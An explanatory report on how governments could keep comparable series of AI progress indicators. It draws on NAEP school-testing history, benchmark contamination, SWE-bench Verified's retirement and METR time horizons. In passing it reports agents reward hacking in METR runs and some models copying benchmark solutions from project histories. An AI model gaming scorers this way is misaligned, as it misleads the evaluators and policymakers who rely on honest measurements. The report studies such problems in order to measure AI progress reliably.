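# Repeated, standardised and official indicators of AI progress for policymakers

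## What the indicators are and why governments want them

Repeated, standardised and official indicators of AI progress are numbers or ratings that an institution publishes at regular intervals, using a fixed method, so that governments can follow how artificial intelligence is changing. For example, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) found that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision) could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. From this report, a minister can learn roughly where AI stood in late 2025 and that the length of task had about tripled in a year. To see whether the next tripling takes another year or only a few months, the minister needs someone to repeat the measurement in the same way every few months.

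An *indicator* is a number or rating that is produced by a stated method and represents some aspect of AI progress. An *instrument* is the test, questionnaire, rating scale or reporting form that produces it. One round of testing or asking is a *wave*, and the results of successive waves, read as a trend, form a *series*. Many instruments in this field are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, adds to this definition that a community of researchers typically chooses the test as its shared framework. Governments care most about the results of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. That group changes with almost every major release, so a series on frontier models tracks the best performance at each point, whichever model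 achieves it.

### Level and change

A single measurement shows a level but not a trend. In November 2025, about 41% of the US workforce used generative AI at work, according to one of three surveys that Allen (2026) compared for the Federal Reserve in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. That figure alone doesn't show whether adoption had stalled or was growing rapidly. Earlier waves of the survey show that the share had risen by 9.7 percentage points in a year, with the strongest growth in the latest quarter. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) defines measurement as reducing uncertainty about something, and monitoring as measurement that continues over time.

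Repeating a measurement helps only if the instrument stays the same. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, produced a score every year, but the organisers had to write new questions each time. Eckersley and Nasser (2017), in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, a collection of AI results for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, called the metric unstable for that reason. They suggested also giving each year's questions to the best entrants from previous years. This is a simple form of linking, which means putting results from an old and a new instrument on one scale.

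### A standard instrument

In Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, compared AI to a car industry that had never standardised horsepower. One company could advertise an engine with 100,000 "foxpower" and another an engine with 700,000 "flypower", and buyers could not tell which was more powerful.

Company announcements still rarely allow a comparison between companies. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The study covers press releases and company blogs, so developers may have more tests in common in their technical documents.

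Two teams can get different results from the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, an article from a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, describes four software packages for running GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The packages word the prompt differently and use different default settings for "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. These choices made little difference on such a simple test. One model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across settings, a spread that chance alone could produce with 198 questions.

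Tests of agents are far more sensitive to testers' choices. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, testers must also choose a scaffold, the software that operates the agent and gives it tools. Switching the scaffold changed the result by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Two teams could therefore publish quite different scores for the same model without either making a mistake.

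Questionnaires have the same weakness. From September 2023 the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", and measured use rose from about 10% of firms to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the wording, because firms could now count AI in marketing, administration and finance. Statisticians call a jump or dip that comes from a change of method a series break. Before the change, several early papers had wrongly taken the low figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms.

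### An institutional home

Series also end, usually because the people running them run out of money or move on to something else. Eckersley and Nasser's collection was active in 2017, and nobody has updated it since. Papers with Code, a website with some 1,500 leaderboards of AI results, shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera. Amazon ran a yearly contest from 2015 to 2017 in which robots picked items from shelves and stowed them, then dropped it. Whittlestone and Clark believe progress had been slower than the company hoped. Slow progress gives a sponsor a reason to stop, but three more years of disappointing results would have been useful to a labour ministry that wants to know when robots will reach warehouses.

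An institution with a mandate can keep publishing an indicator through years when it attracts little interest. It can also supply the indicator to officials who are expected to act on it. A statistics office publishes inflation figures on a schedule, for example, and many central banks have a duty to respond to them. No one has a comparable duty to respond to a score on a research group's website, however good the score is. Government ownership alone doesn't ensure that officials will use an indicator, and Whittlestone and Clark warn of a "measurement body" with no real connection to the officials who make decisions. They recommend starting with small pilot projects that particular policymakers have asked for.

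### The 2021 proposal

The idea that governments should build this capacity themselves comes from that paper. Jess Whittlestone was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Clark had moved to Anthropic, an AI developer. They began by observing that governments already use regular data to manage the economy, roads and epidemics, but for AI they mostly convened experts when a problem came up, which was too slow and haphazard. They allowed that an expert meeting can be the right tool, but a government without continuous monitoring may not know when to call one.

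Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure both AI systems already on the market and research that might reach it later. Their main example of a marketed system was facial recognition. The Gender Shades project (2018) had found that commercial systems performed unevenly across gender and skin type, and a year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found demographic disparities in a test of more than a hundred systems. Whittlestone and Clark proposed making these occasional audits continuous. For research, they proposed tracking publications, benchmark scores and the inputs to progress, such as computing power, data and funding. A rise in computing power, for instance, might give governments warning before any product appeared.

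Governments would set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure, including the combined datasets and indexes, but could hire universities or companies for parts of the work. In-house staff would learn the technology and could advise other departments. According to the proposal, academic and think-tank indexes fell short because their hosts had no government-level access to national data and might not last. Industry could "mark [its] own work" if it wrote its own assessment standards.

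The paper predicted that if governments did nothing, the private sector would fund measurement schemes that suited its commercial interests. A study by Baack and colleagues five years later provides a partial check. Of the people who wrote the benchmarks in their collection, which companies had highlighted publicly, 43.9% had industry affiliations and 0.4% had government ones. The sample probably leans towards industry because companies chose the benchmarks, and it leaves out tests that governments run without publishing the questions.

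Whittlestone and Clark thought the information available to an ordinary customer would be enough, and did not want governments to have privileged access to companies' internal information. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) goes further. It asks policymakers to consider mandatory, standardised reports on what happens inside the companies, such as the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce, because AI may speed up AI research before any customer sees the result.

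### What a government can do with a series

Detecting an acceleration requires a long run of data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight candidate curves to each of four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures. The trend for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, was two to three times as steep as for other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers have focused their training, so it is less clear whether other abilities accelerated as much.

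In simulations for Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a series combining many benchmarks reliably revealed a doubling in the speed of AI progress within two to three months. Detection has taken longer with real data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, but its analysis includes a model from November 2025, so it was finished at least 18 months after the change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists real-time indicators of rapid capability gains among the things the field still lacks.

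A series from an independent tester also lets a government check companies' claims. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured about 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to different test settings. In a later comparison of one leading model from each of eight developers, Epoch AI found no significant difference between the published scores and its own. For GPT-5, the published score was 85.7% and Epoch AI's was 84.5%. The comparison covered only one benchmark, and with standard errors of two to three points it would have missed an exaggeration of less than about four to six points.

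Judging whether a policy worked requires measuring the same thing in the same way before and after it. If the United States had launched a subsidy for business use of AI in November 2025, the subsidy would have looked successful even if it had no effect, because the Census figures would have jumped by seven points that month anyway. Regulators face a related problem with products that change after approval. Whittlestone and Clark note that developers keep updating their systems with new data, so a system that once met a limit on bias needs testing again.

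### The evidence dilemma

The hardest of these decisions is when to introduce a rule, because AI capabilities change quickly and evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on little evidence, may entrench an ineffective or harmful measure, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm in the meantime.

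Governments can also use indicators to trigger rules at thresholds set in advance. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that restraint should begin before developers have systems that can automate AI research. Governments would need to see that point coming, so the paper calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and for whistleblower protection. It also concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. A government willing to set a threshold might therefore lack a reliable indicator to base it on.

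In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion piece on the blog of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Lee Tiedrich (2026) expects better evaluation to make policy decisions faster and more confident. That is plausible for questions about what AI systems can do, but less so for questions about harm, because some harms show up only after many people have used a system. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

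### Capability, use and effect

Much confusion about AI progress comes from conflating capability (what AI systems can do), use (how much people and firms use them) and effect (what changes as a result). Bengio and colleagues report that agents could handle half-hour programming tasks, that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that early evidence showed no effect on overall employment, though demand for early-career workers had begun to fall in some exposed occupations, such as writing. These findings are compatible because a model can pass a harder test before any firm has bought it, and a firm can buy it without changing how many people it employs.

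AI use alone can be measured in several ways. Allen's three surveys put US adoption in late 2025 at 18% for the share of firms that use AI, 41% for the share of the workforce that uses generative AI at work, and 78% for the share of the workforce at firms that have adopted AI. Most of the spread comes from what each survey counts. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, while firms with 250 or more employ over half of all workers and are the most likely to adopt AI. The figures also depend on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. Only 12% of the workforce had used generative AI at work every day in the previous week.

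Effects are the hardest to measure. In 2020, Raymond Perrault, one of the creators of Stanford's AI Index, told Stanford HAI that people could now ask their phones many more questions a day, and asked whether that made them more productive. The same difficulty arises inside AI companies. A company could hand most of its programming to agents and still improve its models no faster than before, if progress was limited by computing power for experiments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tracking both the share of code changes that AI agents complete, which measures use, and the overall pace of AI progress, where an effect would appear. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics for the effects of automated research on progress and on human oversight.

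## How a series stays comparable when the systems and the tests change

Measuring a trend requires keeping the test the same, but an unchanged AI test usually loses its value within a few years, and sometimes within months. One cause is *saturation*, when the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. Another is *contamination*, when a system's training data contains test questions or answers, which can let the system reproduce an answer it could not have worked out.

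Epoch AI points out that two models of different ability can both score 0% on a test, or both score 100%. A test provides information only about models between those extremes, and AI models pass through that range quickly. Designers can widen the range by mixing easy and hard questions, but small differences between models then become harder to detect. In an example from *A benchmark is a sensor*, 1,000 questions of about the same difficulty pick up small differences between models near that level and very little elsewhere. Spreading the same number of questions over a wider range of difficulty leaves fewer that suit any given model.

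School testing has faced this problem for longer. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of US students since 1969, has to reflect what schools teach, and that changes over time. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) describes a "fundamental tension" between keeping the content up to date and the results comparable. NAEP's worst series break came from much smaller changes than a new curriculum.

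### The 1986 reading anomaly

In 1986 the estimated reading performance of American 17-year-olds fell so sharply from its 1984 level that NAEP's staff did not believe it. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) recounts that 9-year-olds' scores also fell, though by less, while 13-year-olds' scores rose slightly. Archie Lapointe, NAEP's executive director, argued that the whole country would have noticed a real decline of that size. According to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988), officials asked commercial test publishers and state testing offices about their own scores, which had not dropped. NAEP held back its planned report on reading trends and looked for a fault.

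Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. That left several small changes in how NAEP had given the test, whose effect they could not estimate from the existing data. A panel for the US Education Department noted that students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had answered more background questions. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reported that the panel suspected these changes had hurt weaker readers in particular. One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, thought the decline was real and pointed to schools' move away from phonics. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast.

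NAEP needed an experiment to explain the fall, so in 1988 it gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to samples of students. The analysis appeared in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990). According to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the researchers concluded that the fall had probably come from asking the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. They also found that average reading performance had slipped slightly at all three ages and recovered by 1988, so the large false drop may have hidden a small real one. NAEP still left the 1986 results out of its trend report.

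"Context" here means the position of a question in the booklet, the questions around it and the time available. A question near the end of a booklet will get fewer correct answers if more students run out of time before they reach it. The statistical method behind NAEP's scores relied on the assumption that context has no effect on answers. *Context Effects*, a page of NAEP's technical documentation, warns that changes in context can cause unacceptably large errors in measurements of small changes over time. The remedy is to present the trend questions in identical forms with identical timing.

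Albert Beaton, the lead author of the 1988 investigation, drew a rule from the episode: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." In his next sentence, he conceded that nobody could follow the rule exactly. The 1990 report also recommended that NAEP use a new question to measure long-term trends only after the question has appeared in two consecutive assessments.

### Linking tests with anchor items

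Test designers can partly follow Beaton's rule by keeping some questions, called *anchor items*, and replacing the rest. After its first mathematics assessment in 1972–73, NAEP published about half the questions and kept the rest secret to reuse five years later. To link its reading results for 17-year-olds, NAEP used 71 shared questions in 1980, 53 in 1984 and 87 in 1988, according to a count that Haertel cites.

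Without anchors, nobody can compare scores on two different tests. If a system gets 60% on an old test and its successor gets 50% on a new one, the successor may be worse or the new questions may be harder. *Item response theory* separates the two explanations by estimating the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, which has one parameter for each question, the probability P of a correct answer is:

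P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A system whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if the system's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units above. (Epoch AI uses a similar S-shaped curve for its combined capabilities index, but applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.)

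The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. An analyst could add 5 to every ability and every difficulty without changing any of the probabilities. Two tests that analysts fit separately will therefore usually have different zero points, as Celsius and Kelvin do. Analysts can use the anchors to work out the distance between those zero points.

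In this invented example, an old and a new test share three anchor items. Each item has a difficulty on each test's scale, and the difference between the two is the shift that converts new results to the old scale. The last two columns show the result if the hardest item leaks into training data before systems take the new test.

| Anchor | Old scale | New scale | Shift | New scale after a leak | Shift after a leak |
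|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Medium | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hard | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Average | | | **1.5** | | **2.0** |

Without a leak, all three anchors give a shift of 1.5, so an ability of 0.8 on the new scale corresponds to 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3 on the old one. After the leak, systems answer the hard anchor correctly far more often, so its estimated difficulty drops to −1.0. The average shift rises to 2.0, and a system at 0.8 on the new scale is now placed at 2.8 on the old one. It seems to have gained 0.5, although its ability is unchanged, and its predicted success on a question of difficulty 2.3 rises from 50% to 62%. The error affects every system on the new test, including any that never saw the leaked question, because they all receive the same shift.

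An analyst who checked the anchors one by one would see that two give 1.5 and the third gives 3.0. The usual response is to stop using the odd one as an anchor. NAEP did this in 1994 with three of its 195 long-term reading questions, which no longer behaved as they had before, and recalibrated them as new. More anchors also help, because a single leak of the same size among 60 anchors would move the average shift by only 0.025. Neither precaution works if all the anchors leak together, since they would all look easier by a similar amount and none would stand out. This is a serious risk for AI benchmarks because their makers often publish all the questions at once.

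Item response theory can't correct for a change in test conditions either. NAEP was already using it in 1986. Zwick (1992) describes how much more cautious NAEP became afterwards about changes that seemed minor.

### Splicing an old and a new version

Surveys often track AI use with a single question, so when its wording changes, they have no anchors to link the old and new results. Statisticians can instead splice the series, which means running both versions for a while and using the overlap to convert one into the other. Suppose that in the same month, 10% of firms report using AI under the old wording and 16% under the new. Later, 20% do so under the new wording. The old figure was 10/16 of the new one during the overlap, so the later estimate under the old wording is 20% × 10/16 = 12.5%.

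The calculation assumes that the ratio still holds, as it would if the old wording always missed the same share of AI users, in this case three in eight. But perhaps the old wording missed a fixed group of firms, equal to 6% of the total, and every firm that adopted AI later would have said yes to either question. In that case, the analyst should subtract six points instead, which gives 14%. The data from the overlap month fit both explanations equally well. To choose between them, the statistics office would have to ask the old question again in a later wave. This is a good reason to keep asking a small sample the old question after a change like the one the US Census Bureau made in 2025.

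A change to a test can affect high and low scores differently, as NAEP found in one of its overlaps, which it calls bridge studies. In 2004 it updated its long-term reading test, admitted more students with disabilities and tested separate samples under the old and new procedures. The average for 9-year-olds was 219 under the old procedures and 216 under the new. The difference was one point at the 90th percentile and seven at the 10th, so a uniform three-point correction would have been wrong for most children. NAEP published both results for 2004 and started a new trend line. Haertel adds that the samples that take the old version are usually small, so each splice between versions introduces some random error, and these errors accumulate over a long series.

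AI tests have the same problem. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* compares 14 pairings of an agent program and a model on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. Most pairings scored higher on the new version. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code program gained the most, 12.1 percentage points, while some pairings did not improve, so no single ratio could convert the old scores into new ones.

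As long as a developer keeps an old AI model available, testers can give it the new test and replace its estimated score with a measured one. NAEP doesn't have this advantage because it can't go back and retest the 9-year-olds of 1984.

### Conditions that testers must fix or report

NAEP's anomaly arose from changes that its staff considered too minor to matter, and many more such changes are possible in an AI test. Anyone who repeats an AI test has to hold constant, or at least report, the exact model version, prompt, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and grading method.

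Changing only the grading software can move a model's score by 15 points. In 2023, users of a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face noticed that the language model LLaMA-65B scored much lower there on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, than in its developers' paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to software. On the same questions, the model scored 63.6% with the test's original software, 63.7% with Stanford's HELM and 48.8% with EleutherAI's evaluation harness, which the leaderboard used.

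The programs treated different things as the model's answer:

- The original software compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest.
- HELM took whatever the model was most likely to write next, so a model that preferred some other word got no credit.
- The harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both the letter and the text after it.

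The prompts also differed slightly in wording. The choice of software changed the ranking as well as the scores. LLaMA-65B ranked above Falcon-40B with the original software and with HELM, but below it with the harness. Some weaker models scored higher with the harness, so applying the same correction to every score would not have fixed the leaderboard. EleutherAI's contributors changed the harness to match the original software, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models.

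When a test measures agents, the computer they work on also affects the score. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processing power, with everything else the same. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the agent began to solve more tasks because it could install large software packages and run demanding programs. Tight limits therefore favour agents that write efficient code over those that can exploit a powerful machine, and generous limits do the reverse. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than three percentage points unless the testers have documented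 and matched their settings.

Scores also vary by chance. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. With the same model and software, the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. A government that publishes one run per wave could therefore report a rise of three points when nothing had changed. Averaging several runs reduces this risk, but only if the number of runs appears next to the score.

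Even the same open model may perform differently depending on which company hosts it. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers off early or returned empty ones. One hosting service never received the setting for how long the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Such faults affected newer models most, and a series on the frontier has to include those models. Epoch AI also cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on one agent test between its own interface and a standard one.

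Developers often change these conditions between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the person who investigated SWE-bench Verified for OpenAI, tracks Anthropic's published results on that benchmark. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used 489 of the 500 tasks and gave the model three tools. It later used all the tasks, removed one tool, turned the model's reasoning off and then on again, and went from averaging five attempts to 25 and back to five. OpenAI changed its method less but used a subset of 477 tasks, so its results were never strictly comparable with Anthropic's. The essay calls for independent organisations to run these tests by a standard method before each release. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) argues more broadly that AI evaluation lacks the shared measurement standards of other sciences.

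### Fixed tools or the best available

Testers also have to decide how much *elicitation* to use, meaning the effort and tools used to draw out a system's best performance on a test. They can give every model the same simple software year after year, or give each model the best software available at the time. Epoch AI considers a standard setup adequate for comparing models but recommends leading products, such as Claude Code, for finding the limits of what AI can do.

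A rise in the series comes from the models when elicitation is fixed, but from models, tools and spending together when each test uses the best elicitation available. A series that uses the best available elicitation shows what a capable user could have achieved at each date. A government worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks needs this series, because attackers will use good tools. It needs the series with fixed elicitation to find out whether new training methods have sped up progress in the models themselves.

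A series that keeps the same setup can make progress look slower than it is, because developers train new models to work with new tools and a setup from 2024 may hold back a model from 2026. A series that uses the best available setup has the opposite problem, since scores can jump because the setup has improved. According to the change log of *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI upgraded its agent software, test environments and limits on text length in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI gave the test a new version number, retested the key models and removed the older results from its default graph. Joining the old and new scores would have made the upgrade look like a burst of AI progress.

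Running both versions costs more, but a widening gap between their results shows that better tools and larger budgets are contributing more of the progress.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI rejected its own coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, about 18 months after introducing it as a new standard. It released the benchmark in August 2024 as an improved selection from an older one, after software engineers had screened 1,699 tasks and kept 500. Each task presents a real fault or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model changes the code, and automatic tests that it can't see check whether the change works. Developers soon began to quote the score with almost every major model release.

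On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and it urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, code could pass one task only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the instructions.

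That percentage amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible to pass honestly, a perfect programmer would have scored about 84%, and the best models were already at 81%. The benchmark had in effect saturated well below 100%. OpenAI examined only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the total number of flawed tasks could be higher. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10%.

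Contamination made the scores even harder to interpret. OpenAI used its model GPT-5 to prompt three other models about the tasks: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce details of the original solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of one task's description and solution word for word when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of these, the hidden tests required a setting that the instructions did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorised the setting from the project's later release notes.

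Flawed tests lower scores and contamination raises them, by amounts that differ from model to model, so no simple adjustment can correct the old series. A rise of a few points in late 2025 might reflect better programming or better recall of the answers.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but it became unreliable even faster. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A model that solved only the sound tasks would have scored about 70%, so at least ten points of the top score came from broken tasks. Some of those had tests so weak that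 incomplete solutions could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones the industry uses. But the tasks are public, so others can check its findings. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "flawed" on its site.

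### Goodhart's law and secret questions

A test can lose its value even if none of its questions leak. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. For example, when American states used their own tests for high-stakes decisions, scores rose, but NAEP scores tended not to confirm the gains, according to studies cited in *One Approach to Detecting the Invariance of Proficiency Standards Over Time*. RAND's *The Use and Misuse of Test Scores in Reform Debate* attributes part of the rise to "teaching to the test" and considers NAEP less vulnerable to it. NAEP's founders had planned not to publish results for individual schools, so teachers had little reason to prepare students for it.

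An AI developer can train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble a popular benchmark. The model will improve at those tasks, but perhaps not much at the wider work they represent, and a search for leaked questions would not detect the problem. A better check is to compare the benchmark with a test that developers have no incentive to train for, and see whether the gap grows. This matters more when a government attaches a rule to an indicator, because developers then have more reason to aim for a particular score. If a high score triggers restrictions, they may even want a lower one.

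Keeping a test's questions secret protects it from leaks and makes it harder to train for, but also prevents outsiders from checking it. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because the tasks and solutions were public, and Hugging Face could explain the LLaMA scores because the grading software was public. Similar faults in a secret test might go unnoticed for years. Secrecy also weakens with use, since testers must send the questions to whoever hosts the model. Epoch AI notes that some testers avoid developers' own services for private benchmarks because these services often give weaker data security guarantees.

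NAEP compromised by publishing some questions after each assessment and keeping the others secret for later. The published questions showed the public what the test was like, and the secret ones were used to measure the trend. But NAEP could not reuse published questions, and by the early 1980s it was running short of questions that went back to the first assessments. An AI test would use up its questions faster, because testers run it with every major release. Makers of public benchmarks can at least put the data behind a password and add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the file and remove it from their training data. OpenAI recommends both, along with more tests that experts write privately from scratch.

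### Freeze, refresh or replace

The institution that runs a series can freeze the test, refresh it gradually with an overlap, or replace it and declare a break.

Freezing a test follows Beaton's rule most closely. NAEP kept its long-term trend tests almost unchanged through the 1990s, and Haertel thinks they may have become worse at measuring change as they went out of date. The mathematics objectives of the early 1970s, for example, included calculation with a slide rule, which measures something quite different once schools stop teaching it. NAEP's governing board suspended the science trend in 2004 because much of the content was out of date. Frozen AI tests also depend on old software. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its systems. Freezing suits a secret test that is still far too hard for current models, but only until they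 catch up.

Refreshing a test keeps it useful for longer but requires constant maintenance. According to the Terminal-Bench 4.0 announcement, for example, the maintainers removed eight tasks, including two that had saturated and two whose solutions had become public, and repaired 19 others. They count a task as saturated when every model in the latest generation solves it in all five attempts. When the first part of the version number changes, testers must run the models again. When the second part changes, they only need to regrade the saved answers, and when the third changes, the old scores still stand. Removing easy tasks lowers the average score even if the models stay the same, so a reader who compared scores across versions would underestimate progress.

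Replacement is the right choice when what needs to be measured has changed. In the early 1990s, NAEP introduced reading and mathematics tests with many more written answers and extended problems, and it started new scales for them. Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars since 1997, has repeatedly tightened its tests and marks ratings from different periods as incomparable, as *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out. The same would apply if a government moved from testing whether AI can answer biology questions to testing whether it can plan an experiment. The government would lose its long trend by declaring a break, but if it didn't declare one, it could end up acting on a change that never happened.

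An institution can combine these policies. NAEP has run a modern test alongside its older trend test since the 1980s, and the two trends don't quite match, partly because the tests cover different content. Running both is also expensive. NAEP postponed the trend test planned for 2016 to 2020 and then to 2024, mainly for budget reasons.

Running the old and new tests on the same AI systems links their results only while both tests can tell those systems apart, so the new test has to be ready before the old one saturates. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23% to 80% in eight months. A government that tested once a year could have missed nearly all of the period when that benchmark was useful, and so missed the chance to link it to a successor.

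## Independent test series: task time horizons and combined benchmark scores

Two research organisations outside government keep series on AI capability that have continued as individual benchmarks were introduced and fell out of use. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures tasks by how long they take people and reports the length of the tasks each new model can complete. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

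METR's chart is a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for non-technical readers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's article *Against the METR graph* quotes that line as a sign of the chart's influence.

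### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to complete each one as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of experience on average and usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without a reliable time, METR uses an expert's estimate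 or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

METR then chooses a scaffold by trying the AI model on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on every task in the main set. Agents sometimes get credit from the scoring program without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking, so software and human reviewers look for suspicious runs and correct the scores. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

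From these results METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write it is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the S-shaped logistic curve used in item response theory, plotted against the logarithm of t. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one minute to two minutes is as large as the step from one hour to two hours.

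When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is 50%, whatever the value of b. For a chance of 80%, the bottom of the formula has to equal 1.25, so (t/h)^b has to equal 0.25. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, t is 15 minutes, which is the model's 80% time horizon. A steeper curve gives a different answer:

| Length of task | Chance of success if b = 1 | Chance of success if b = 2 |
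|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 80% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |

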